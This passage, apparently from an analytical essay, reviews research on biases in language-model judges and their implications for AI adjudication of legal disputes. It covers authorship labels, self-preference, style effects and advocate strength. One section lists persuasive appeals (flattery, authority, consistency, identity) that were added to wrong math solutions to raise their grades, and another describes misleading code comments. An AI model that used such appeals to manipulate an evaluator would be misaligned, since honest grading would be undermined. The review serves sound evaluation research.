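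Here h is the original list of activations, v is the direction associated with a cue, and α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding v to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered the answer's score, as the cue would have. Subtracting v from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back close to the original. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. A direction taken from a different type of cue had roughly half the effect, which suggests that the cues partly share a mechanism.

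This is better evidence of causation than a correlation between activations and scores. However, it comes from three types of unfavourable cue, and the main results include no separate figure for prestige or authority. Xu and colleagues claim only that pushing the activations along these directions is enough to change the score, so the model may normally produce the lower score in another way.

The activations cannot show whether the lower score is a mistake. Even if a model were right to score unsourced medical claims lower, some internal state would still have to lower the scores, and Xu and colleagues' method would detect it just as easily.

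### When an expert label is reasonable evidence

A defender of the judge models could say that preferring an expert's answer to a factual question is good reasoning, because experts are right more often than laypeople. This is correct on the Bayesian account when the judge has to take part of the answer on trust. For example, a model comparing two explanations of how a drug works cannot run the trials itself, and its memory of the subject may be faulty.

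If the models use labels as evidence in this way, the labels should matter more for factual answers than for stories, since readers can judge a story from its text alone. The results for date labels fit this prediction. GPT-4o favoured the newer text by 30 points on the factual pairs and 16 on the creative ones, and Llama by 37 and 14. Gemini, Gemma and Qwen3 also shifted more on the factual pairs, though by smaller margins. Some preference for the newer explanation is sensible, because one from 1950 may well be out of date.

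By contrast, the advantage of the human label was larger for stories than for factual answers, rising from 6 points to 16 for GPT-4o, from 7 to 25 for Qwen3 and from 6 to 11 for Llama. Human authorship does not make a story better, at least if the task is to pick the better story, so the evidential defence fails for stories, where the effect is largest. It may still hold for the expert label, which Marioriyad and colleagues tested only on factual answers.

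To address the objection, Xu and colleagues asked three graduate students to compare answers with and without four of the cues, including authority, on a scale where 3 meant equal quality. The students' average ratings stayed between 2.96 and 3.04, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the models overreacted. But the students saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answer was the same, whereas the models scored one version at a time. A person who saw only the version marked "[citation needed]" might have scored it lower too. The check also did not include the prestige cue.

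A label's value as evidence also depends on who attached it. In these experiments, the researchers assigned labels without regard to who had written the texts, but the models had no access to that information. A litigant who can describe his own adviser as a leading expert will do so whether or not it is true. If good and bad arguments are equally likely to carry the label, it is not evidence of quality. An expert witness's credentials can be better evidence because the other side can challenge them.

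A cleaner experiment would attach the expert label to an answer with an error that the judge model reliably detects without labels. If the label made the model prefer that answer, the verdict would not be sensible trust, because the model would have deferred on a point it could check itself.

### Whether removing names is enough

The simplest remedy is to delete the label. The label's average effect on recent models appears to be small, but the evidence comes from scoring single texts, not choosing between two. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing quality of four of Popov's own documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_ChatGPT". Each model scored each document 152 times under each of six filenames.

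Naming a language model as the author, rather than using the author's own first name (Sergey) or no name, changed the average score by −0.09 for GPT, +0.12 for Claude and −0.20 for Gemini. The effects on individual documents were larger. Changing only the filename moved Claude's average score for one document by up to 0.85 points. Gemini scored one document 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey" and another 0.35 points lower, and these differences nearly cancelled in the overall average.

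The effect also depended on how the model received the document. In a check on one document, Popov found that putting Claude's name in the filename raised Claude's average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when he uploaded the document as a file. A court testing a judge model would therefore have to submit documents the same way it does in real cases.

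Removing the author's name from a text doesn't remove the author's style. In a second study, Popov had the three families of models write 90 texts and then score them. When the filename named no author, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how well each family wrote. Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher, and Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower. Naming the judge's own family in the filename of these texts, instead of a rival family, added only 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini, so deleting the name would leave most of their advantage in place.

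The rest doesn't necessarily mean that the models recognised their own work. A model that prefers short sentences will tend to write them and to reward them in other writers' arguments. Whether the cause is recognition or shared style may not matter much to the losing party.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a cue. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same list of 200 one-sentence ingredients for a story. Each model picked 20 ingredients and repeated the task 30 times, and all ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Because the models wrote no prose, only the choice of ingredients could reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier still identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

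Without labels, the judges showed no general preference for their own selections. An apparent preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. When they labelled the same selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model", the average rating rose by 0.43 points, with an increase for all ten judges. Hiding the author was therefore enough to prevent a general self-preference in this task, even though a determined investigator could have identified the author. Popov's result suggests that it is not enough for ordinary prose, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

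None of these experiments used legal arguments, where style may reveal even more about the author. A homeowner who represents himself will not write like a barrister, so a judge model can tell their submissions apart without a label.

If a court removes names, it should remove them from both sides. Marioriyad and colleagues found that "unknown" was the least favoured source, and the models Popov tested generally gave a document a lower score when it had no name than when it had a person's name. A party who filed anonymously against a named opponent could therefore be worse off than if both had signed.

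A court could also have a separate model rewrite both submissions in the same neutral style. Chae and colleagues did this to 90 research proposals before repeating their label test. The judges still rated a proposal about 0.2 points higher overall, on a ten-point scale, when the label described it as their own, so rewriting doesn't make it safe to leave the names in. Rewriting may also remove one of the barrister's points along with the barrister's tone.

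## Rewording an argument while its content stays the same

Even with names removed, two submissions differ in their wording, and a court would need to know how much the wording affects the verdict. Researchers can measure this with a matched rewrite, a second version of an argument with the same content in a different style. Like a label swap, this is an invariance test, but it is harder to do well because rewording a sentence can easily change what it claims.

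### Making and checking a matched rewrite

Suppose a researcher wants to test the owner's argument in the builder's dispute. The researcher starts by listing its claims:

1. Clause 8 makes the owner liable for extra work only if he agreed to it in writing beforehand.
2. He agreed to nothing in writing.
3. A telephone call is not writing.
4. He therefore does not owe the £3,000.

The plain version states these four sentences in order. An ornate version might read: "In writing, and beforehand: on those terms alone does clause 8 make the owner liable for extra work. Of writing there was none. There was a telephone call, and a telephone call is not writing. The £3,000, therefore, he does not owe." This version changes the rhythm and word order but makes the same claims, in the same order and with the same certainty.

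A less careful rewrite might add: "The builder knew clause 8 perfectly well, yet he gambled on a hurried remark when a text message would have protected him." Unlike the plain version, this suggests that the builder knew the clause, that the owner spoke in a hurry, and that a text message counts as writing. A court could consider all three when deciding whether the builder reasonably relied on the call. If the owner won more often with this version, the judge model might have been responding to the merits.

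Figures of speech can cause the same problem. Lawyers argue by analogy, so a strict checker might count the ferryman comparison in the builder's eloquent submission as an extra reason rather than decoration. Changing the tone can also change the content. For example, removing "probably" from "the call probably does not satisfy clause 8" makes the claim stronger. A researcher can safely remove "we respectfully submit", because it expresses politeness rather than doubt.

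To check a rewrite, someone who hasn't seen the original list of claims should list the claims in each version, noting how certain each one is and which conclusion it supports. The two lists should match. The researcher should also confirm that readers notice the difference in style, because a judge model could easily pass the test if the two versions sounded alike.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an argument's logical quality from its rhetorical quality. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it, while rhetorical quality is the argument's power to persuade an audience. A matched rewrite should change only the rhetorical quality, so it should not add an invented reference, which makes a premise look more acceptable.

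Language models can reword arguments easily, but they can also change the content. *CLEAR* (2025) describes a manual check of arguments that Llama 3.1 had tried to improve. When the original contained references, the model sometimes invented more. It also tended to copy the original's stylistic quirks, so asking a model to "improve" an argument may add content while leaving much of the style unchanged.

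### Style compared with ordinary rewording

A score may change after a rewrite simply because the text is different, as it can when an irrelevant date is changed. Researchers can check for this with a control paraphrase, which rewords the argument without making it longer, more ornate or more confident. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) included one in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, a large test of how models grade research ideas. They had DeepSeek-V3 write variants of 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences. Some variants changed the style, for example by using grander language or emphasising novelty, while others changed the substance by removing the support for an idea, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information.

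Their Style Bias Index subtracts the score of a plain version from the scores of both the styled version and the paraphrase, then compares the two differences. The plain score cancels out, which leaves:

Style Bias Index = average of |score of styled version − score of paraphrase|

Because the index uses absolute values, it counts random changes as well as bias, as a flip rate does. The fair baseline would be the average absolute difference between two neutral paraphrases.

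Ji and colleagues also measured how often a judge scored the better idea strictly higher. With ordinary judging, the index was 0.566, and the judges scored the better idea higher in 50.4% of the pairs that differed in substance. When the weaker idea also had the more persuasive style, they did so in 55.4%. Because a tie counts as a failure, judges that often give equal scores could do better than chance and still end up near 50%.

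Two of the five variants that Ji and colleagues classify as purely stylistic may also change the content. The "verbose" variant adds detail, and the "overconfident" one states claims with greater certainty. Some of the index may therefore reflect a reasonable response to the changed content.

Ji and colleagues then added a module that identifies a text's style and instructs the judge not to reward it. The index fell only to 0.501, while the success rates rose to 75.9% and 89.9%. If the module only removed the influence of style, recognition of substance should not have improved so much more than style bias fell. The module learned from ideal labels for the texts, and if those labels separated hollow or flawed ideas from sound ones, the module may have given the judge part of the answer.

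### Length, grammar and factual errors

An earlier experiment shows what can go wrong without matched versions. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, quality of English and number of factual errors. GPT-4, Claude-1, crowd workers and 20 better-qualified annotators then compared the answers in pairs. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings. On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

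| Answer | Crowd workers | Expert annotators | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

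Both models preferred a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one. This isn't clearly a mistake, because the short answer contained less information and the prompt asked the models to consider the level of detail. Both models are also old, and stronger ones may favor length less.

The result for grammar is harder to defend. GPT-4 rated correct answers in poor English 90 points below fluent answers with major factual errors, while the experts rated them 216 points above. But GPT-4 had written each version separately, so the answers differed in advice as well as grammar. In the published examples about coping with stress, the ungrammatical answer recommends avoiding alcohol and nicotine, and the standard correct one doesn't mention them.

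As a remedy, Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 better at penalising factual errors but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgements. Separate ratings also help a reader see whether a high overall score came from the language or the facts.

### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

Mathematics has a clearer standard of correctness than general advice. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to math solutions that all contained deliberate errors, then asked 14 judge models to grade them from 0 to 5. The problems came from six benchmarks and ranged from school arithmetic to university-level questions. The researchers did not reword the original solutions.

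Hwang and colleagues tested seven kinds of rhetoric:

- Consistency appeals claim that the judge has approved similar work before.
- Majority appeals claim that most people agree with the solution.
- Flattery praises the judge's expertise.
- Reciprocity appeals point to the writer's effort and ask for fair treatment in return.
- Pity appeals mention the writer's difficulties or limitations.
- Authority appeals claim that an expert has checked the work.
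- Identity appeals suggest that approving the solution fits the judge's role as a logical model.

Each judge model has 42 average scores, one for each combination of seven kinds of rhetoric and six benchmarks. The table shows how many of these scores rose, counted from the published results, and the largest rise and fall relative to the original score.

| Judge model | Scores that rose, out of 42 | Largest rise | Largest fall |
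|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30 | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23 | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Hwang and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the most robust model, although GPT-4o mini's scores rose less often. A reciprocity appeal raised GPT-4o's score by 4.2%, which was only 0.14 points on the five-point scale. Most of its scores fell. Majority appeals lowered them on every benchmark, by an average of 4.5%, while consistency appeals raised them by an average of about 1.7% and reciprocity appeals by about 1.6%.

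Authority appeals raised the scores that Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave by 53% on one benchmark with 40 problems. Larger models were not reliably less vulnerable, since Qwen2.5 72B had a larger maximum rise than the 14B version. But the two also differed in how often their scores rose, so the maximum rise alone is a poor measure of which is more vulnerable.

Hwang and colleagues report that consistency appeals raised scores by an average of 3.55% across four of the judges. They averaged only the cases in which the score rose, so random variation alone would make the result positive. The experiment also had no control that added a neutral sentence, so it can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of adding any text. The consistent differences between kinds of rhetoric are better evidence that the meaning of the sentences mattered.

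The original grades were a larger problem than the effect of rhetoric. Without any added persuasive sentences, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these faulty solutions averages of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them 2.6 to 3.3. Some credit for partly correct reasoning is reasonable, but failing to find the error matters more than raising a grade by a tenth of a point. Because every solution was wrong, the experiment also can't show whether rhetoric would lead a judge to prefer a wrong solution to a correct one.

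Hwang and colleagues then had Qwen2.5 14B compare two solutions to each of 100 problems, in both orders, and added rhetoric only to solution A. Without the rhetoric, A won 36% of comparisons, B won 41% and the rest were ties. A's share rose to between 40.5% and 42% with five of the six kinds of rhetoric in the published table, and fell slightly with pity. Most of the gains came from ties. With a consistency appeal, for example, A gained 6 percentage points while B lost half a point. If a tie counts as half a win, no kind of rhetoric produced a net shift of more than 4 points in A's favour, and a shift that small could easily be chance with 100 problems.

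Combining two kinds of appeal had larger effects on individual grades. Consistency and identity appeals together raised the scores that Qwen2.5 14B gave by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. With single appeals, telling this model to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some kinds, including consistency, but barely reduced the effect of reciprocity and identity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the model often included the persuasive language in its justification.

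### Code that does the same thing

Computer code comes closer to a true matched rewrite, because a researcher can change how a program looks without changing what it does. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026), Moon, Hwang and colleagues collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect programs in five programming languages. They renamed variables, inserted comments or added unused functions, then asked judge models whether each program was correct.

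The largest effect came from comments that misdescribed the task. On Java programs, they reduced the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%, but raised the share of incorrect programs that it rejected from 63.3% to 78.5%. The comments mainly made GPT-4o more willing to call any program wrong, so its average accuracy across the two groups fell by only about 6 points.

A comment claiming that the code was correct had the opposite effect. GPT-4o accepted 91.8% of the correct Java programs but rejected only 51% of the incorrect ones. Hwang and colleagues could not make this comparison because all of their mathematical solutions were wrong.

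Renaming the variables is closest to rewording an argument. When Moon and colleagues replaced ordinary names with strings of 24 random letters, GPT-4o rejected 55.8% of the incorrect Java programs, down from 63.3%. Both versions run the same way, but people would also find the second harder to follow, so part of the decline may come from that difficulty rather than from a mistaken preference for complex-looking code. The other models tested, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also vulnerable to such changes. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not solve the problem.

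A reworded legal argument cannot be checked by running it, as a program can, and two lawyers can disagree about whether it still says the same thing. A legal experiment should therefore have independent checkers compare each rewrite with its original, report how often they agreed, and leave out the pairs they disputed.

### References, tone and relevance

One experiment appears to show that language models are not easily swayed by style. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, each with one web extract supporting "yes" and another supporting "no". They tested GPT-4, Claude Instant, Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM. An extract's win rate was the share of comparisons in which the model gave the answer that extract supported, averaged over both orders of presenting the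 two extracts.

Wan and colleagues used Claude Instant to edit some of the extracts by adding scientific references, making the tone more neutral or confident, or adding information. Compared with a control edit that added a short, polite closing line, the stylistic edits generally had no effect or lowered the win rate. Edits that made an extract more relevant to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when they only added a sentence stating what the text was about.

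Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility. The evidence supports this contrast, but it doesn't show that the models ignored surface cues altogether. Announcing the topic is also a surface cue, because it adds no evidence about aspartame. Nor does a negative effect show that a model ignored a cue. Some of the rewrites changed whole paragraphs and may have removed words that linked the extract to the question.

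Some of the edits were also not matched rewrites, because adding information changes an argument's merits. A genuine reference can make a claim easier to check, but a model that can't open an added reference has little reason to trust it, so ignoring it may be sensible. The result agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that added citations barely changed a judge's scores.

The task may explain much of the difference between this experiment and the one on mathematics. Wan and colleagues asked models to answer the question, not to grade the argument. When they asked models to rate how convincing extracts were from 1 to 5, the ratings had little correlation with the win rates. A phrase that raises an argument's grade may not change which side wins, so a court would have to test how wording affects the verdict itself.

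Moon and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lee and colleagues that found judge models sensitive to expressions of doubt. A hedge often changes the strength of a claim, so sensitivity alone isn't evidence of bias. A fair test would need a known answer that justifies a particular level of confidence, so that the experimenter could tell whether the judge rewarded or penalised well-placed caution.

### Polished judgments with the wrong law

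Legal writing provides a more realistic but uncontrolled example of good language with weak content. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. One part required a written judgment on a set of facts. The official committee and GPT-4o each marked the models' judgments, and GPT-4o had the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. Candidates needed 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors to pass.

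| Writer | Legal provisions, out of 30: committee / GPT-4o | Language, out of 10: committee / GPT-4o | Total, out of 100: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The committee gave all three judgments zero for their use of legal provisions. The models had cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions, or repeated the ones in the question without interpreting them. GPT-4.1 had also invented a legal issue that the facts did not raise. Yet its judgment looked so professional that at first it seemed sound even to the committee.

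GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 out of 30 for the same provisions. Its total scores for the candidates were only 5 points apart, while the committee's were 29 points apart. This is more serious for a court than a small preference for elegant prose, because GPT-4o missed errors in the part of the work that mattered most.

Karp and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's focus on surface characteristics. Good style may have misled GPT-4o, but the marks for Bielik suggest that it wasn't the only cause. The committee found Bielik's justification unintelligible and gave it 3 out of 10 for language, yet GPT-4o gave it the same mark for legal provisions as the two fluent judgments. General leniency, or an inability to check Polish procurement law, would explain that mark better than a preference for polished writing.

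The study also covered only three judgments and one model grader. To separate the effects of style and law, as Suttle and Lillis also try to do for advocates' submissions, researchers would need to rewrite the same judgment at several levels of polish while keeping its legal errors. They would then need versions with better and worse law in the same style. Correcting the citations could raise GPT-4o's mark for provisions by at most 2 points, so it would be more informative to remove all the provisions and check whether the mark fell.

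## Exchanging stronger and weaker advocates in hard cases

A matched rewrite changes an argument's wording but keeps its points, whereas hiring a better lawyer usually improves both. Suttle and Lillis studied this second, more realistic situation by having language models of different ability argue both sides of real appeals. They assigned sides at random and counted how often the better advocate won.

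### The cases, the advocates and the judges

The experiment uses 15 appeals in which at least one judge dissented: five from US federal courts of appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. The American cases were chosen at random from an earlier collection by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme. The others were the most recent split decisions of their courts. OpenAI's o1 model condensed the judges' opinions in each case into three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

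Four advocate models then argued the cases: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Suttle and Lillis picked them to cover a range of persuasiveness. Each advocate had to write the strongest argument for a named party in at most 300 words, while staying honest and faithful to the facts. For half of the arguments, the advocate received only the facts and the central legal question. For the other half, it also received a summary of the real parties' arguments. This produced a bank of 1,200 arguments, five for each combination of case, party, advocate and prompt.

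The judges were 20 configurations of language models, mostly the same models run with different amounts of reasoning. They ranged from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to small models such as GPT-5 nano and Qwen3 8B. Newer models have since replaced even the strongest of them. In each trial, the judge read the facts, the legal question and one submission for each side, without being told who wrote the submissions. It had to work out how a court in that country should decide and name the winner on the last line. Each configuration decided 600 trials for each of the two advocate prompts, for a total of 24,000.

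### Why random assignment removes the merits

If GPT-5.1 always argued for the owner in the builder's dispute, and the owner usually won, nobody could tell whether the owner won because of GPT-5.1's advocacy or because of clause 8. Randomly assigning advocates to parties solves this because each advocate then argues for each party about equally often.

Let s be the probability that the judge finds for the owner when the two advocates are equally good. Suppose that the stronger advocate, A, adds e to the chance of whichever side it represents. Then:

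A's chance of winning for the owner = s + e

A's chance of winning for the builder = (1 − s) + e

Average = 1/2 + e

Averaging A's win rates on the two sides cancels out s. For example, if the judge leans towards the owner (s = 0.7) and A adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning, A wins 80% of the time for the owner and 40% for the builder, which averages 60%. Any excess over 50% must come from something in A's submissions.

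Everything that belongs to a party rather than to its advocate is part of s, including the law and the facts, any sympathy for the party, the judge model's memory of the real ruling, and any benefit from being first in the prompt. Prompt order would otherwise be a problem, because the side that won the real case always came first. The o1 summaries may also favor the real winner, since they draw on opinions by judges who had already decided the case, but that would affect both advocates equally.

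Assigning sides at random balances them only on average. Each pair of advocates met about 100 times across 15 cases, or roughly seven times per case, so one advocate will sometimes have had the easier side more often than the other. This adds noise to the comparison but does not systematically favour either advocate. Running every pairing twice, with the sides exchanged, would remove that noise.

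One-sided cases would leave the advocates little room to change the verdict, which is why the experiment needed hard ones.

### Two formulas for persuadability

Suppose advocates A and B meet in N_AB trials, of which A wins W_A and B wins W_B. Pairwise persuadability is:

p₂(A, B) = |W_A − W_B| / (2 × N_AB)

Population persuadability combines all six pairs that four advocates can form, with N as the total number of trials:

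p_pop = Σ |W_A − W_B| / (2 × N)

Both run from 0 to 0.5, and p₂ is simply the distance between the better advocate's win rate and 50%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, at its higher reasoning setting, the highest pairwise score was 0.2328 when the advocates had not seen the real arguments. In 116 trials, that corresponds to 85 wins against 31 (counts inferred from the reported fraction):

p₂ = (85 − 31) / (2 × 116) = 54 / 232 = 0.233

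The stronger advocate therefore won 73% of the time.

If the two sides exchange lawyers, the chance of winning for the party that had the stronger advocate falls from s + e to s − e, in the notation above. The change is 2e, or twice the pairwise score, so a win rate of 73% means that exchanging the advocates alters a party's chance of winning by about 47 percentage points on average. This is the same kind of net shift as in a label swap and is far larger than most of the label effects, but exchanging advocates also changes the content.

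### How far the advocate decided the outcome

Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the 20 configurations and two prompts. The score for the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, ranged from 0.13 to 0.41. The stronger advocate therefore won 58 to 70% of trials on average (Suttle and Lillis round the upper figure to 71%) and 63 to 91% in the most unequal pairing. The table gives results for eight configurations when the advocates had not seen the real arguments.

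| Judge model | Population score | Highest pairwise score | Stronger advocate's win rate | Change in a party's chance if advocates are exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.103 | 0.233 | 73% | 47 points |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 0.224 | 72% | 45 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 0.110 | 0.172 | 67% | 34 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.170 | 0.319 | 82% | 64 points |
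| DeepSeek, without reasoning | 0.185 | 0.397 | 90% | 79 points |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 0.195 | 0.319 | 82% | 64 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 0.201 | 0.352 | 85% | 70 points |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 0.131 | 63% | 26 points |

The large commercial models were usually less persuadable than their smaller versions. GPT-5 nano is the clearest exception, but a judge can also score low by guessing. More reasoning generally went with lower scores among the large commercial models and with higher scores among several of the others. Only one of these differences was statistically significant, for GPT-5 nano when the advocates had seen the real arguments.

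### How much of the score is chance

Both formulas take the absolute value of a difference, so luck can only raise them. If two equally good advocates met 100 times, one would probably win a few more trials than the other, and the formula would record the surplus as persuadability. For n independent trials the expected score is:

E[p₂] ≈ √(2/π) × 0.5/√n ≈ 0.4/√n

With 100 trials this is 0.04. Population persuadability is an average over six such pairs, so a judge that ignored the advocates would also score about 0.04.

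Even the lowest population score is twice that, and an average over six pairs would rarely reach 0.08 by luck if all the trials were independent. Suttle and Lillis tested the advocates' win rates against 50%, rather than relying on the score being above zero, and found a significant effect for every configuration. The ranking of the advocates also supports this finding, since chance would not make judge after judge find GPT-4o the least persuasive.

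Chance distorts comparisons between judges. When one advocate is much better, it will almost never fall behind by luck, so a score of 0.20 is hardly inflated, while a good part of a score of 0.08 may be due to luck. With 600 trials, two unrelated judges would have to differ by roughly 0.06 before the gap was convincing, so the first three rows of the table are effectively tied.

The trials are not fully independent, because the experiment reused arguments. If one of GPT-5.1's five submissions for a party was unusually good, it would have won several trials. If the 100 trials for a pair carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the expected score under chance would be 0.08, as high as the lowest result. Researchers could measure the actual expected score under chance by randomly exchanging the advocates' names on whole submissions, recalculating the score, and repeating this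 many times.

The highest pairwise score is more sensitive to chance because it is the largest of six gaps. With 100 independent trials per pair, it would average about 0.08 by chance alone. That is small compared with DeepSeek's 0.40, but it matters for GPT-5 nano's 0.13.

### Did judges favour advocates from their own family?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each supplied both advocates and judges, so part of the effect could come from judges preferring text like their own. The formulas would count this as persuadability because they don't account for why an advocate won. Suttle and Lillis report no test for such a preference.

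A judge's preference for its own model family can't explain the main result. The most unequal pairing usually set GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, and because both come from the same company, such a preference would help both. DeepSeek judged no advocates from its own family, yet its highest pairwise score was far above that of GPT-5.1, which judged submissions that included its own. A family preference could still have influenced other contests, such as those between Claude and Gemini.

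Claude judges may choose Claude's submissions more often than other advocates' simply because Claude is a good advocate, so a higher rate isn't enough to show bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this measure can be. Models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers to 194 general prompts, making 9,312 judgments in total, and no judge assessed its own answers. By this measure, Qwen seemed strongly biased towards its own family (0.160) and Yi not biased at all (−0.004). But these scores closely tracked how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95.

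Their correction keeps the family of the writer fixed and changes the judge:

Family lift = support for family F from F's own judge − average support for F from the other judges

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a lift of 7.6 points. The two families were equally biased toward their own answers, but the difference in answer quality had made this hard to see. All four lifts were positive, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

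Awuni and colleagues suggest that familiarity partly explains the family effect. The judges found text from their own model family more predictable, and controlling for this in a statistical model reduced the effect by 61%. They treat that figure as descriptive, not as proof of the cause.

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) controlled for answer quality by collecting human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models, then checking whether a judge scored its own answers higher than those ratings predicted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and they also favoured answers from other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own lower than predicted.

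Both studies used models older than most of the judges in the legal experiment, and neither used legal tasks. For hard cases, the correction used by Awuni and colleagues is also more practical, because it doesn't require people to agree on which argument is better. The legal data are public, so anyone could compare Claude's win rates with Claude models as judges and with other judges. A 7-point increase would matter, because the large commercial judges have population scores of only about 0.10.

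### Giving the advocates the real arguments

The more important question is whether the stronger advocate wins through better legal points or through more attractive wording.

The two advocate prompts give some evidence about why judges favour GPT-5.1. One includes a summary of what the real lawyers argued, which can supply good points that an advocate would otherwise miss. If the reason is that GPT-5.1 raises points the other advocates miss, giving them all the same summary should narrow the gap and lower persuadability.

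Access to the same legal points barely changed the gap between advocates. Suttle and Lillis report that the population score fell in 14 of the 20 configurations, though their published figures show 13 falls, six rises and one tie. None of the changes was significant, and the average score across all 20 fell from 0.137 to 0.131. The highest pairwise score averaged 0.255 before and 0.256 after, so sharing the legal points did little to help the weakest advocate against the strongest.

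They then ran a more direct test in which two copies of an advocate model argued against each other. Only one of the two copies had seen the real arguments. The table shows how often the informed copy won, in about 100 trials for each combination.

| Judge model | GPT-4o as both advocates | GPT-5.1 as both advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 52% |
| DeepSeek, without reasoning | 68% | 59% |
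| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 60% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 59% | 54% |

The informed copy won more often in all eight contests, but only DeepSeek's 68% was significant by itself. Across the four judges' combined trials, the informed GPT-4o won about 61% of the time and the informed GPT-5.1 about 54%. The weaker advocate thus gained more from the summary, as expected if it had been missing points that the stronger one could find unaided.

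Suttle and Lillis calculate a p-value of 0.0039 for eight wins out of eight, which is the chance of eight heads in eight coin tosses. It doubles to 0.0078 if eight losses would also have counted as a finding. The calculation assumes eight independent contests, but the judges read submissions by the same two advocates on the same 15 cases. In the extreme case, where the four judges' results always matched, there would be only two independent results, and two wins out of two happen by chance one time in four. The combined result for GPT-4o is firmer evidence because it uses the size of the win as well as its direction.

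The summary may also have changed the form of the submissions, because an advocate that reads a professional argument can borrow its phrasing and order as well as its points. The test therefore makes it likely that content matters, but it does not show that content produced the whole gain.

### American, English and Irish cases

Language models have probably been trained on much more American law than Irish law, and the next test uses this difference. An advocate with little relevant law to draw on can offer less substance and has to rely more on presentation. If substance persuades judges, the choice of advocate should matter most in the American cases.

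The results mostly fit the prediction. Across the 40 combinations of judge and prompt, persuadability was lower for Ireland than for the United States in 34, lower for Ireland than for England and Wales in 32, and lower for England and Wales than for the United States in 28. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged with reasoning, persuadability was 0.255 for American cases, 0.212 for English ones and 0.079 for Irish ones. The variation between countries was significant in 13 of the 40 combinations, spread over eight configurations.

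The opposite result, with persuadability highest for Irish law, would also have had a plausible explanation, because a judge that knows little Irish law has less reason to resist a good advocate. Suttle and Lillis mention this possibility when they explain why they chose three countries. Because the theory could accommodate either result, this test is weaker than one that could have refuted it.

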